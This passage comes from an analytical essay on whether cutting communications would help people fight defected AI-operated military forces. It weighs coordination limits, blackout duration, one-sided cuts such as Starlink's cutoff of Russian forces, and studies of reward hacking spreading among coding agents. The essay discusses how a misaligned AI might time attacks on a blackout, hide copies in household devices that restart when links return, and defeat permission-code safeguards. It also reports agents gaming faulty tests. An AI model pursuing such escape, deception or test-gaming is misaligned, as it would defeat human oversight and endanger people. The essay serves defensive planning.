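so in almost two cases out of three at least one unit goes to the wrong bridge.

About 93 per cent of the time, at least eight of the ten units go to the right bridge. That is enough for an attack that can spare two units, but not for one in which each unit has an essential job, such as clearing mines or destroying the only air defence radar.

The alternative is to choose the bridge in advance. All ten units then go to the same place, but they ignore anything they learn on the way. If the attack needs all ten, a fixed plan with a 50 per cent chance of still being right is better than ten good independent judgments, which are all right only 35 per cent of the time. If it needs only eight, the independent judgments are much better. A separated force therefore has to choose between acting together and adapting, and the right choice depends on how many units can go to the wrong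 place without the attack failing.

Copies may not make independent errors. The table shows what happens if all ten units sometimes share one reading, right or wrong, and otherwise judge independently.

| How often the units share one reading | All ten right | All ten wrong | Units split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35% | Almost never | 65% |
| Half the time | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Always | 90% | 10% | Never |

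In every row, an average of nine of the ten units are right, but shared errors produce a few complete failures instead of many small mistakes. This helps a force that has to act as one but hurts a search, where one correct unit may be enough. It also makes deception more effective, since a decoy that fools one copy may fool all ten, and in a blackout a unit that later recognizes the decoy can't warn the rest.

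Different AI models already make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, and two closely related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that interpret images, which are closer to what a drone needs. Errors had a correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. Seventeen models together had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.

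These models all answered the same questions, whereas copies on a battlefield would see different scenes, which should make their errors less alike. But the copies would also be more alike than any of these models, so their behaviour probably falls somewhere between the first and last rows of the table. Human officers who learned the same doctrine can also make the same mistake, as when a whole staff assumes that tanks can't cross a forest. But officers differ more than copies do, so they would probably disagree more often and all fail at once less often.

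### Two generals and a messenger

Even in a severe blackout, a few messages may get through by courier or by a drone that flies between groups. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses a puzzle about two generals to show why it is harder than it looks for units to agree on a new plan through such messages.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses, so neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who might be captured crossing the valley between them. General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B knows that A won't attack without the acknowledgement,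 but doesn't know whether A has received it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on, so the generals never attack, even if every message gets through.

The proof assumes that some exchange of messages guarantees a joint attack, and considers the shortest one that works. It must contain at least one message, because otherwise B would never hear about the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message gets lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

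The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge, and that messages that might not arrive can never create it. Greater intelligence doesn't help, so two copies of the best AI model would have the same problem.

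Real forces usually start with a plan, whereas the puzzle assumes that the generals have none, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* also makes clear. Halpern and Moses note that people can share common knowledge by belonging to a community, as all licensed drivers know what a red light means. For computers, the equivalent is information installed before the machines join the network. An attack schedule loaded into every drone would be common knowledge, as would an army's doctrine or a commander's intent that every captain heard in the same room. Both sides can build common knowledge before a blackout. Once it starts, people can add to it by meeting face to face, and machines may be able to do the same if they gather closely enough to exchange messages that are certain to arrive.

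Commanders can also accept some risk, because the proof rules out only guaranteed coordination. If General A sends seven messengers and each has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, the probability that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99 per cent. Most generals would attack at those odds, and programmers could give a machine a similar threshold. In practice, unreliable messages make coordination slower and riskier but do not prevent it.

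The blackout could serve as a signal. A defected AI might instruct all its machines to attack a few hours after they lose contact. But a broken antenna could trigger an attack by accident, a risk that a general's conditional orders share. Different links may also fail hours apart, so some machines would attack early or alone, which would warn the humans about the rest. The side that cuts the links could avoid this timing problem by telling its own units the time beforehand.

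### Why it is hard to plan for every case

A capable AI might try to avoid the problem by writing a plan before the links fail, with an instruction for everything each unit might see. Computer scientists have studied how hard this is, using a model in which several agents share a goal, each sees only part of the world, and each follows a rule that chooses its next action based on everything it has seen so far. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots that must meet on a grid as quickly as possible. They can't see each other, and sometimes a robot tries to move but stays where it is.

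Such plans get large quickly. If a unit sees one of two things at each step, such as enemy or no enemy, and then either advances or waits, it needs instructions for 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different histories over five steps. That allows 2⁶², or about five billion billion, possible sets of instructions for one unit. The planner also has to choose all the units' instructions together, because a separated unit's best action depends on what the other units will do, which depends on things that the unit can't see. A commander who sees every report can deal with each situation separately.

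Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan for even two agents, when each sees only part of the situation, is among the hardest problems in a class called NEXP. For any planner, however intelligent, the time needed to find the best plan in every case grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. This limit does not apply when a single agent can see everything.

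This result covers only the worst cases and the best possible plan, though, and armies have never needed the best one. Goldman and Zilberstein note that settling for a plan close to the best doesn't remove the difficulty in general, but some kinds of problem are much easier. They found efficient methods for certain tasks in which one agent's actions don't affect what happens to another or what the other agent sees. Two hundred drones that each patrol their own square of countryside come fairly close to meeting this condition, unlike an assault in which ground robots must wait for drones to destroy the guns.

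A separated AI force would therefore probably keep much of its ability to harass people over a wide area, but lose much of its ability to carry out complicated assaults. Human forces face the same difficulty, and some communication would help both sides a lot. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that when agents can talk directly, sharing what each has seen is enough for the best possible joint control. Even a short-range radio would let a group of drones share sightings and act together again.

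Machines can also get information about each other without a radio. If only one robot fits on a spot, a robot standing there can infer that its partner is somewhere else. Drones can watch each other fly, and Russia's V2U drones reportedly carry coloured markings so that members of a group can recognise one another. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) put language models in charge of simulated swarm members that could see only their immediate surroundings. Success seemed to depend more on watching neighbours than on the content of their messages. Watching helps only machines that stay within sight of each other, and night or smoke may prevent it.

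### What happens when researchers test it

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can coordinate without talking. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues use a two-player game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or she can signal at no loss of points by switching a light on or leaving it off. The light is useless unless both players already agree on what it means. Otherwise, the sensible choice is to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points.

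The models often took the risk of relying on the light instead. In one round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro treated a lit lamp as the natural signal for a cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Gemini did well with a copy of itself because it used the same code every time. But telling a model that its partner was a copy did not generally help. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical model, it removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. It acted as if it shared a code with its copy, but it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

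GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine such tasks. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer. Giving all the players a short written statement of general coordination principles beforehand did help, and armies write doctrine for much the same purpose. With the statement, the models consistently took the safe 5 points in the cat and dog game.

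Copies have more trouble when they need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on a range of games, each played once, and told them only that the other players were running the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 matched a standard prediction for players who choose independently. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models did well when both players had to match, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions, because both copies picked the option that seemed obvious.

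Larger groups did worse. In two-team games with four to six players in total and three possible actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in most types of game. The researchers left the two strongest models out of these games because of cost, so the results are for models of roughly the size a drone or vehicle might carry.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) calls this problem the "symmetry trap". In one of its tests, two copies had to clear a table of eight balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With no randomness in their choices, the copies never finished. They chose the same ball, detected the collision, made the same change and collided again. Calling one Leader and the other Follower did not help, because the names did not settle which balls each should take. Adding randomness sometimes led the copies to choose different balls, but it made them worse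 at tasks in which both had to choose the same ball.

The mathematics is unkind to randomness in larger groups. If ten drones each pick one of 20 targets independently and at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is only

(19/20) × (18/20) × … × (11/20) ≈ 6.5%

and their choices cover about eight different targets on average. For a force with plenty of drones, wasting two in ten may be acceptable. Yuan and colleagues found a better solution, which is to have each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team from the scene in front of it, then take the part that its fixed role gives it. In their tests this raised the success rate to 99.6 per cent, from 71.1 per cent for agents that tried to predict each other.

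Drones could do something similar with serial numbers. Number 7 would attack the seventh target from the west, number 8 the eighth, and so on. This works if they all see the same 20 targets. But if a hill hides the third target from number 7, it miscounts and attacks number 8's target, and nobody attacks the seventh. Every agent in Yuan and colleagues' tests saw the same scene, but scattered units in a blackout would see different ones.

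People can also coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that they often agree on whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham who had answered the same questions. The models often matched or beat the people, and models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. The people did better when the obvious answer depended on culture. For example, when asked to choose the same time of the week as a stranger, they overwhelmingly picked Saturday night, while the models split mainly between two answers.

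More reasoning did not help the models coordinate, and sometimes made them worse at it. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing what others would choose mostly settled on 2000. Models frequently chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. This works poorly for coordinating with people, but copies of a model that all use the same rule could coordinate on 1979, and human opponents might not expect it.

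None of these experiments involved weapons, and stronger models have appeared since. A defected AI that expected a blackout could also give its machines roles, codes and meeting places in advance, which would solve most of the problems in these games. Its copies would still have to cope with surprises, and the experiments give little reason to think that being copies would be enough for that. Human units face the same problem, because they see different parts of the battlefield even though they share doctrine, rehearsals and a culture. The AI side's advantage here therefore looks smaller than one would expect from the argument about copies.

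### Could a blackout stop the defection from spreading?

Apart from its tactical effects, an early blackout could keep some AI systems loyal if they can pick up bad behaviour from each other.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents that write software. Each agent received an instruction not to cheat and a programming problem with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

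Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Cutting the connections after that first round would probably have kept many of the later cheaters honest.

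The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. This suggests that restarting a machine with a clean memory might remove some of what it picked up from others, although people would first have to reach the machine.

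Cheating on a software test is very different from attacking one's own army, and not every model copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A blackout would not stop a defection that came from the model's own training, because every copy would already carry the cause and could defect when its circumstances prompted it, without hearing from another copy. People deciding whether to cut the links might not know whether a defection was spreading between copies or came from their training.

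Links can carry warnings as well as bad examples. When honest agents in the large networks posted messages about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30 per cent. In a smaller test with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. An early blackout could protect loyal machines from the defectors' influence, but it would also stop loyal machines from warning each other and from telling people which machines had defected.

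## Does the answer change the longer the blackout lasts?

Both sides start a blackout with the fuel, ammunition, charged batteries and information they already have. These stocks are nearly full in the first hours, when preparation matters most. Some run out within days, and within weeks each side depends on what it can repair or make. The result of the relative-loss test can therefore change during a single blackout, perhaps more than once.

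### The first hours

Defected AI-operated forces that expected the blackout would probably be most dangerous just after it began. Their batteries would be full and their target lists recent, while human headquarters might still be finding out which links had failed. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that would suit this period. In this scenario, hijacked robots, driverless vehicles and drones take explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers about a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Because the tanks don't move, each machine could receive its part of the plan before the links failed.

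Information about moving targets goes out of date much faster than information about fixed ones. A command post that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within π × 30² ≈ 2,800 square kilometres after one hour, and nine times that area after three. Roads narrow the search, but a drone with an old position would still have trouble finding the post. Human gunners have the same problem with mobile launchers. As a blackout goes on, both sides will probably attack more fixed targets, including the AI side's servers and the power stations and bridges that people need.

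Without somewhere to recharge or refuel, a fleet of Mavic 3 drones would be on the ground within an hour and a fleet of MQ-9A Reapers by the second day. The Mavic 3, a camera drone that both armies have used in Ukraine, flies for up to 46 minutes in still air, according to its manufacturer, DJI. General Atomics says its much larger Reaper can fly for up to 27 hours.

A drone on the ground can remain a threat for longer. The small drone in the earlier power example used 210 watts for 30 minutes, so its battery holds 105 watt-hours. If it landed beside a road and ran only a one-watt motion sensor, it could wait 52 hours and still have half its battery, enough to fly for 15 minutes. A convoy commander could not assume the road was safe just because no drones were flying.

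### The first days

Human forces may recover some of their fighting power over the next few days. Signallers lay wire, couriers learn the roads, and neighbouring commanders agree in person who will cover which ground. If a captain dies, a lieutenant who knows the plan takes over. Soldiers can get diesel from a farm and ask residents which way the machines went. None of this restores long-range strikes, but *H*₁ could be higher on the third day than after the first hour.

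Crewed units also bring much of what they need with them. The US Marine Corps equips a Marine expeditionary unit to operate for 15 days without resupply. The unit has about 2,200 people, including infantry, mechanics and medical staff, and its own aircraft. A Reaper drone can fly for 27 hours at a time, and it can fly again if it lands where someone can refuel and service it. To last as long as the Marines, the AI side would need its own equivalent of their mechanics and truck drivers.

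An army would probably run short of ammunition before food. A battalion of 600 soldiers eating three ration packs a day, at about 0.65 kilograms each, needs 1.2 tonnes of food. Eighteen howitzers firing 100 shells each a day, at about 45 kilograms a shell, use 81 tonnes. If trucks arrive less often because nobody can tell the depot what the guns need, infantry could hold a village for a week while the artillery behind them had no shells to fire.

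People wear out too. A wounded soldier may wait hours for transport that nobody can call, and officers who have slept three hours a night make worse decisions by the fourth day. Machines don't tire, but many need help with things a soldier does without thinking. Mud on a camera can blind an otherwise working robot. A machine gun needs a new belt of ammunition, and a drone needs a fresh battery. An AI side with robots that can do these jobs would last much longer than one that had relied on human ground crews until it defected.

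Strike drones are a kind of ammunition, since each one destroys itself when it attacks. If an AI side had 500 drones that could find their own targets and launched 100 a day, it would run out in five days. It could save them for important targets, but that would give people time to move, hide and make repairs.

It's unclear which side would adapt faster. Drones within reach of a container near the front could get new software in minutes, while a human battalion might need a day to work out a new tactic and another day to send it to the next battalion by courier. People would have the advantage where adapting meant physical work, such as stretching nets over a road or welding a cage to a truck.

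### Weeks and months

After a few weeks, the comparison depends mainly on whether the AI side controls repair and production. Suppose it has 1,000 ground robots, and 5 per cent break down or are damaged each day. Without repairs, 1,000 × 0.95ᵗ robots remain after *t* days. If a workshop quickly returns nine in ten of the lost robots to service, the daily loss falls to 0.5 per cent. If factories also deliver 20 new robots a day, the force grows towards 4,000, the size at which daily losses equal production.

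| Time since the links failed | No repairs | Repairs | Repairs and 20 new robots a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 857 | 985 | 1,045 |
| 30 days | 215 | 860 | 1,419 |
| 90 days | 10 | 637 | 2,089 |

These invented figures count only the robots, not how well they fight without links. If humans keep half their fighting power throughout, the AI side has kept a larger share after three days in all three cases. After 30 days, it has kept only about a fifth of its robots if nobody repairs them, so the blackout favours humans. If factories are replacing its losses, the AI side is stronger than when the blackout began, and humans would have to grow even faster to pass the relative-loss test.

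Vermeer supposes that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence might be able to survive and function without human maintainers. If so, people gain little by waiting, and a blackout could hurt them more each week it lasts. If the AI still needs people, they could win by withdrawing technicians from its power stations, guarding the warehouses that hold spare parts, and waiting for its machines to break down. That would give the AI a strong reason to attack early, which could make the first days more violent.

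An essay from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the electricity grid and make the parts that keep data centres working. It estimates that the specialised chips that run AI models last about five to seven years. Few governments would keep up a blackout for nearly that long, so over a few months the AI side would have more trouble with electricity and cooling than with worn-out chips. The essay also argues that an AI would find it hard to persuade or force all the skilled workers it needed to help. A blackout would make this harder, since the AI could no longer pay or threaten someone in another city.

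In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could do without people altogether. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median forecast is 50 years.

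Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' bodies and know-how. He imagines an early humanoid robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. People still climb telephone poles and work in crawl spaces. They also know which settings stop a particular chip-making machine from failing, and much of that knowledge isn't in any textbook. Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, that companies have a strong reason to train AI on the jobs that limit chip production, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

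But a defected force doesn't need to meet Cotra's standard, because it only has to last longer than its opponents. A warehouse of spare batteries and motors could keep it going for three months even if it could never make another motor. Cotra also asks about an AI that directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he doubts that people would put up with it. In a blackout, such an AI could direct only the workers it could reach over local links, such as those inside one factory.

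A blackout would disrupt industry spread across the world, whoever ran it. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for jobs its machines can't do. Even if robots did those jobs, the mine's operators would need to know what to ship, and the factory's operators would need to know when it was coming. An AI side with everything in one region would therefore last longer than a larger one with its mines, chip plants and assembly lines on different continents.

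Over a few months, how much industry the AI side already controls matters more than how fast that industry could grow. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. At that rate, output would rise by only about 19 per cent in three months (2^(1/4) − 1). A factory that could make 20 robots a day at the start would make about 24 a day by then.

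### Could locally controlled defences hold out?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks local defences could make an AI takeover much harder. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 fills the land with factories and then kills almost everyone, using biological weapons first and then drones against the survivors. Kokotajlo (2025) reproduces and answers Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

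Buterin sets three conditions for such defences to succeed. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, including defence against drones, and Consensus-1 must not control them all. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence. Buterin doesn't expect a clean human victory, but thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking.

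A blackout would help with the second and third conditions by closing many routes for hacking and propaganda, but it would come too late if the AI had already planted its software in the defences. Buterin also expects new manufacturing methods to let communities make more of their own protective equipment without global supply chains, which a town cut off for months would need to do.

Kokotajlo agrees that measures like these might prevent a quick and total AI victory, but doubts that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war. Even if France, for example, protected its power grid and networks from hacking, it would still have to defeat what Kokotajlo calls "a huge force of robots/drones/etc." By then, the AI's factories in the United States and China would be building that force.

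His objection is hard to answer with a blackout. Suppose France has 100 units of fighting power and the AI side has 1,000. If a blackout leaves France with 80 and the AI side with 400, France passes the relative-loss test but still faces a force five times as strong as its own. If the AI's factories then add 100 units a month, the AI side will be back to 1,000 in six months. Distance might protect France for a while, since the robots would have to travel thousands of kilometres from their factories, but France would have to use that time to build or destroy something.

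In a discussion with Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden suggested that even the United States could have several military forces run by different AI systems. He worried that these systems might all be misaligned and agree to overthrow people together. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people instead. Finnveden thought the AIs would probably find some way to talk to each other. A blackout would make it harder for the AIs to bargain with each other, but also harder for people to offer one of them a better deal.

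### What a long blackout does to civilians

People also depend on communications for things other than fighting. Vermeer lists financial systems, public safety, traffic control and the industrial controls that run critical infrastructure, and expects an internet shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm. How many people suffered would depend on which services failed and for how long. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages or even a complete breakdown of supply chains. No modern economy has been through a blackout on that scale, so this warning is based on argument rather than measurement.

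Civilian harm would reduce human fighting power too. If the pumps stopped in a city of a million people, giving each person two litres of drinking water a day would require 2,000 tonnes daily, or 100 loads in trucks that carry 20 tonnes. The army would probably have to supply many of those trucks and drivers. Doctors would have to divide their time between soldiers and everyone else, and some soldiers might leave to look after their families. The AI side has no population to feed, but it needs electricity, so it might protect a power station that also served a city.

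Repairs could take longer than in past emergencies. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues note that trained people might be scarce if robots had taken over much of the repair of infrastructure. People would then need to switch off machines they no longer trusted while still needing them to mend power lines. This makes long blackouts worse for a highly automated country, even if human crews could do the work in principle.

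### A blackout that nobody can switch off

A commander who closes a network can usually open it again, but a high-altitude nuclear explosion could permanently damage equipment. The fast first part of the electromagnetic pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre near its maximum, which is enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it.

Computers inside buildings would be harder to damage. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce those 500 volts to about 50. Large data centres may have similar protection, and many modern devices have some defence against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a weapon.

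Covering a large country would also take many weapons. An explosion less than 100 kilometres up could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75 per cent of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at that strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would have to recover between detonations, and nobody knows how long that takes.

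The pulse might even damage the human side's backup communications more than the AI side's weapons. Long wires pick up more of its energy than short ones, so a field telephone on several kilometres of copper wire could be more vulnerable than a small drone. Fibre-optic cable would not carry the surge, though the equipment at each end might still fail.

A slower part of the pulse could cause catastrophic damage to electricity transmission. That might cut power to the AI's servers, but it would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. To other nuclear powers, the pulse would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for using a pulse sensibly, including that it harms the AI more than people, are extremely unlikely to all be met at once. If people knew where the AI was running, cutting power to those data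 centres would probably be better.

### What preparation could change

Gruetzemacher's framework lists five things an AI needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. An AI needs all five to function worldwide, but some may be enough in one region. A blackout affects only the networks, so an AI side that still had power, robots and a factory in the same region might survive it.

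The framework matches responses to the severity of the incident. Class 0 covers monitoring and isolating systems, up to a single facility. Class 1 includes cutting networks, shutting down groups of data centres and disabling robots, so most deliberate blackouts would be Class 1. Class 2 means shutting down power and production over a wide area. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity was about to lose control of its future, because it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

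Gruetzemacher, like Vermeer, treats removing the AI as a separate task from containing it. Before a blackout, an AI might split a copy of itself among thousands of household devices and add a small program that detects when people are restoring the links. The program would then reassemble the copy and restart it. People who restored communications too soon could face the AI again, with less food and fuel. The blackout might therefore have to last as long as the search for hidden copies, which is hard to plan for.

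Gruetzemacher proposes a safeguard that would give people more control over how long the machines could fight. Robots would need regular cryptographic permission codes from equipment under human control, and hardware that software can't override would check for them. If each code lasted 24 hours, every robot that depended on them would stop within a day of the start of a blackout. Couriers could take new codes to robots that people still trusted. The scheme would fail if the AI had taken the equipment that issues the codes or built robots without the check.

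That makes timing important. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A government might face the situation in the first column of the robot table if it acted while people still ran the factories, but the one in the last column if it waited until the AI ran them.

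Governments can also prepare people to live through a longer blackout. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and backup power, and wants large power stations to have a shutdown control that people can operate by hand and no hacker can bypass. Stockpiles cost money, but Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries able to withstand ordinary AI accidents could also gain an economic advantage over less resilient rivals. Gruetzemacher hopes that such preparations might deter an AI from trying to take control, because leaders would be more willing to cut the links if they knew the population could cope. An AI could wait out the blackout if it expected hunger to make the government restore communications after three days.

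## Can communications be cut for one side only?

Even a fairly weak cut to communications can pass the relative-loss test if it spares human links. Suppose a general blackout leaves human forces with 40 per cent of their fighting power and defected AI-operated forces with 50 per cent. The ratio of human to AI power falls by a fifth, so the blackout fails the test. Now suppose people can cut some of the AI side's links while sparing nearly all their own, leaving human forces with 95 per cent of their power and the AI side with 80. This does far less damage to the AI side, but the ratio rises by about 19 per cent (0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19). People also keep enough strength for difficult operations, such as seizing a data centre.

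### How SpaceX cut off Russian forces

The closest real case of a one-sided cut came in early 2026, when SpaceX stopped Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink while Ukrainian forces kept access. Starlink's 2025 outages were accidents that affected every user.

Russian troops had got their Starlink terminals on the grey and black markets, and by January they were fitting them to drones in large numbers. The cheap Molniya strike drone has an average range of 30 kilometres. Crews could steer one fitted with a terminal into vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Ukrainian jamming did little to stop these drones.

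Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, asked SpaceX to act. The measures came in stages, which is probably why accounts date the cut from 1 to 5 February. One was a speed limit of around 75 kilometres an hour, a figure The Record attributed to a Ukrainian military outlet. Russian strike drones usually fly faster than that, so their pilots would lose control of them, while a terminal on a roof would keep working.

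A speed limit treats Russian and Ukrainian command posts the same, so Ukraine also drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. In *Countering russian drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners how to register. Military communications officers entered each terminal's unique identification number in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, and companies applied through a government website. Civilians had to visit a service centre with proof of identity, and anyone with more than one terminal had to bring them all.

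The separation caused Ukraine some disruption. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that approved terminals could work only when stationary or moving slowly, and that officials at first updated the list once a day, so some users had to wait for service. But according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), Serhiy Beskrestnov, the ministry adviser responsible for the issue, said the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time and the army had no serious problems. Beskrestnov had an interest in calling the project a success, but Ukrainian forces were attacking successfully that same week, which suggests that the disruption was small.

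### What Russia lost and Ukraine gained

Hundreds of Russian terminals stopped working, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*. RNZ (2026) reported that Russian war bloggers complained that passing information between units and command posts now took hours instead of minutes. Russian crews also had to use more conspicuous antennas, which made the crews easier to find and attack.

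Ukraine's General Staff counted 130 to 160 clashes a day in the week after the cut, down from 180 to 200, a fall of about 24 per cent between the midpoints. If Russian fighting power fell by the same share and Ukraine's didn't change, the ratio of Ukrainian to Russian power rose about 31 per cent (1 / 0.76). This is only a rough guide, because a count of clashes doesn't measure how well either army fights. Russia could also replace some of what it had lost. A Ukrainian military spokesman in the south said Russian forces made fewer strikes with piloted drones but dropped more glide bombs.

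Other substitutes soon followed. By 9 February, Beskrestnov was reporting mass deliveries of terminals that used Russian satellites, although the commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade thought Russia would need about six months to find a real alternative to Starlink. The effect of a one-sided cut can therefore start to fade within days, so the side that makes the cut has to act quickly.

The Conflict Intelligence Team, which tracks the war through open sources, saw little opening. Its *Sitrep for Feb. 13-16, 2026* (2026) found no panic or collapse among Russian troops and no significant loss of command and control, though perhaps some slower reactions. To show that all was well, Russia's defence ministry released a video of signallers mending a telephone wire, a kind of link that SpaceX couldn't switch off.

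Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gain since June 2023. The news agency AFP calculated this from Institute for the Study of War data, in a report published in BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026). Ukraine and military analysts considered only 72 of those square kilometres Russian-controlled. Moscow had claimed the other 129, nearly two-thirds of the gain, but Russia may never have firmly held them.

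Other things had also changed besides the Starlink cut. OSW's *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war* (2026) reports that Ukraine had sent in additional forces, two brigades by some accounts. The Russian government had been slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its own soldiers relied on. Ukraine had also spent months destroying Russian air defences, and a Russian blogger claimed that it had sent 300 to 400 drones at once into one small sector.

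The Institute for the Study of War changed its view of the cut as more evidence came in. In February it thought the counterattacks were probably an opportunistic response to favourable conditions, including Russia's communications trouble, Interfax-Ukraine reported. By May it had concluded that Ukraine planned the operation well in advance and began it no later than 29 January, before the cut. Its *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) calls the loss of Starlink a "strong catalyst" but not the main cause. This later view fits the dates better. The cut probably made a well-prepared attack go further, but nobody has shown that it would have moved the front by itself.

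### Would an approved list work against defected AI?

Ukraine knew which terminals were its own, and Russia had no control over the list. Neither condition would hold as fully if a country's own AI defected. Ukraine's Hornet strike drones, for example, use both AI and Starlink, according to Russian bloggers. If the Hornets defected, their terminals would already be approved, and someone would have to find each one and take it off the list. A list also identifies terminals rather than the people or programs using them, so an approved terminal at a loyal headquarters could carry messages for a defected AI on the same local network.

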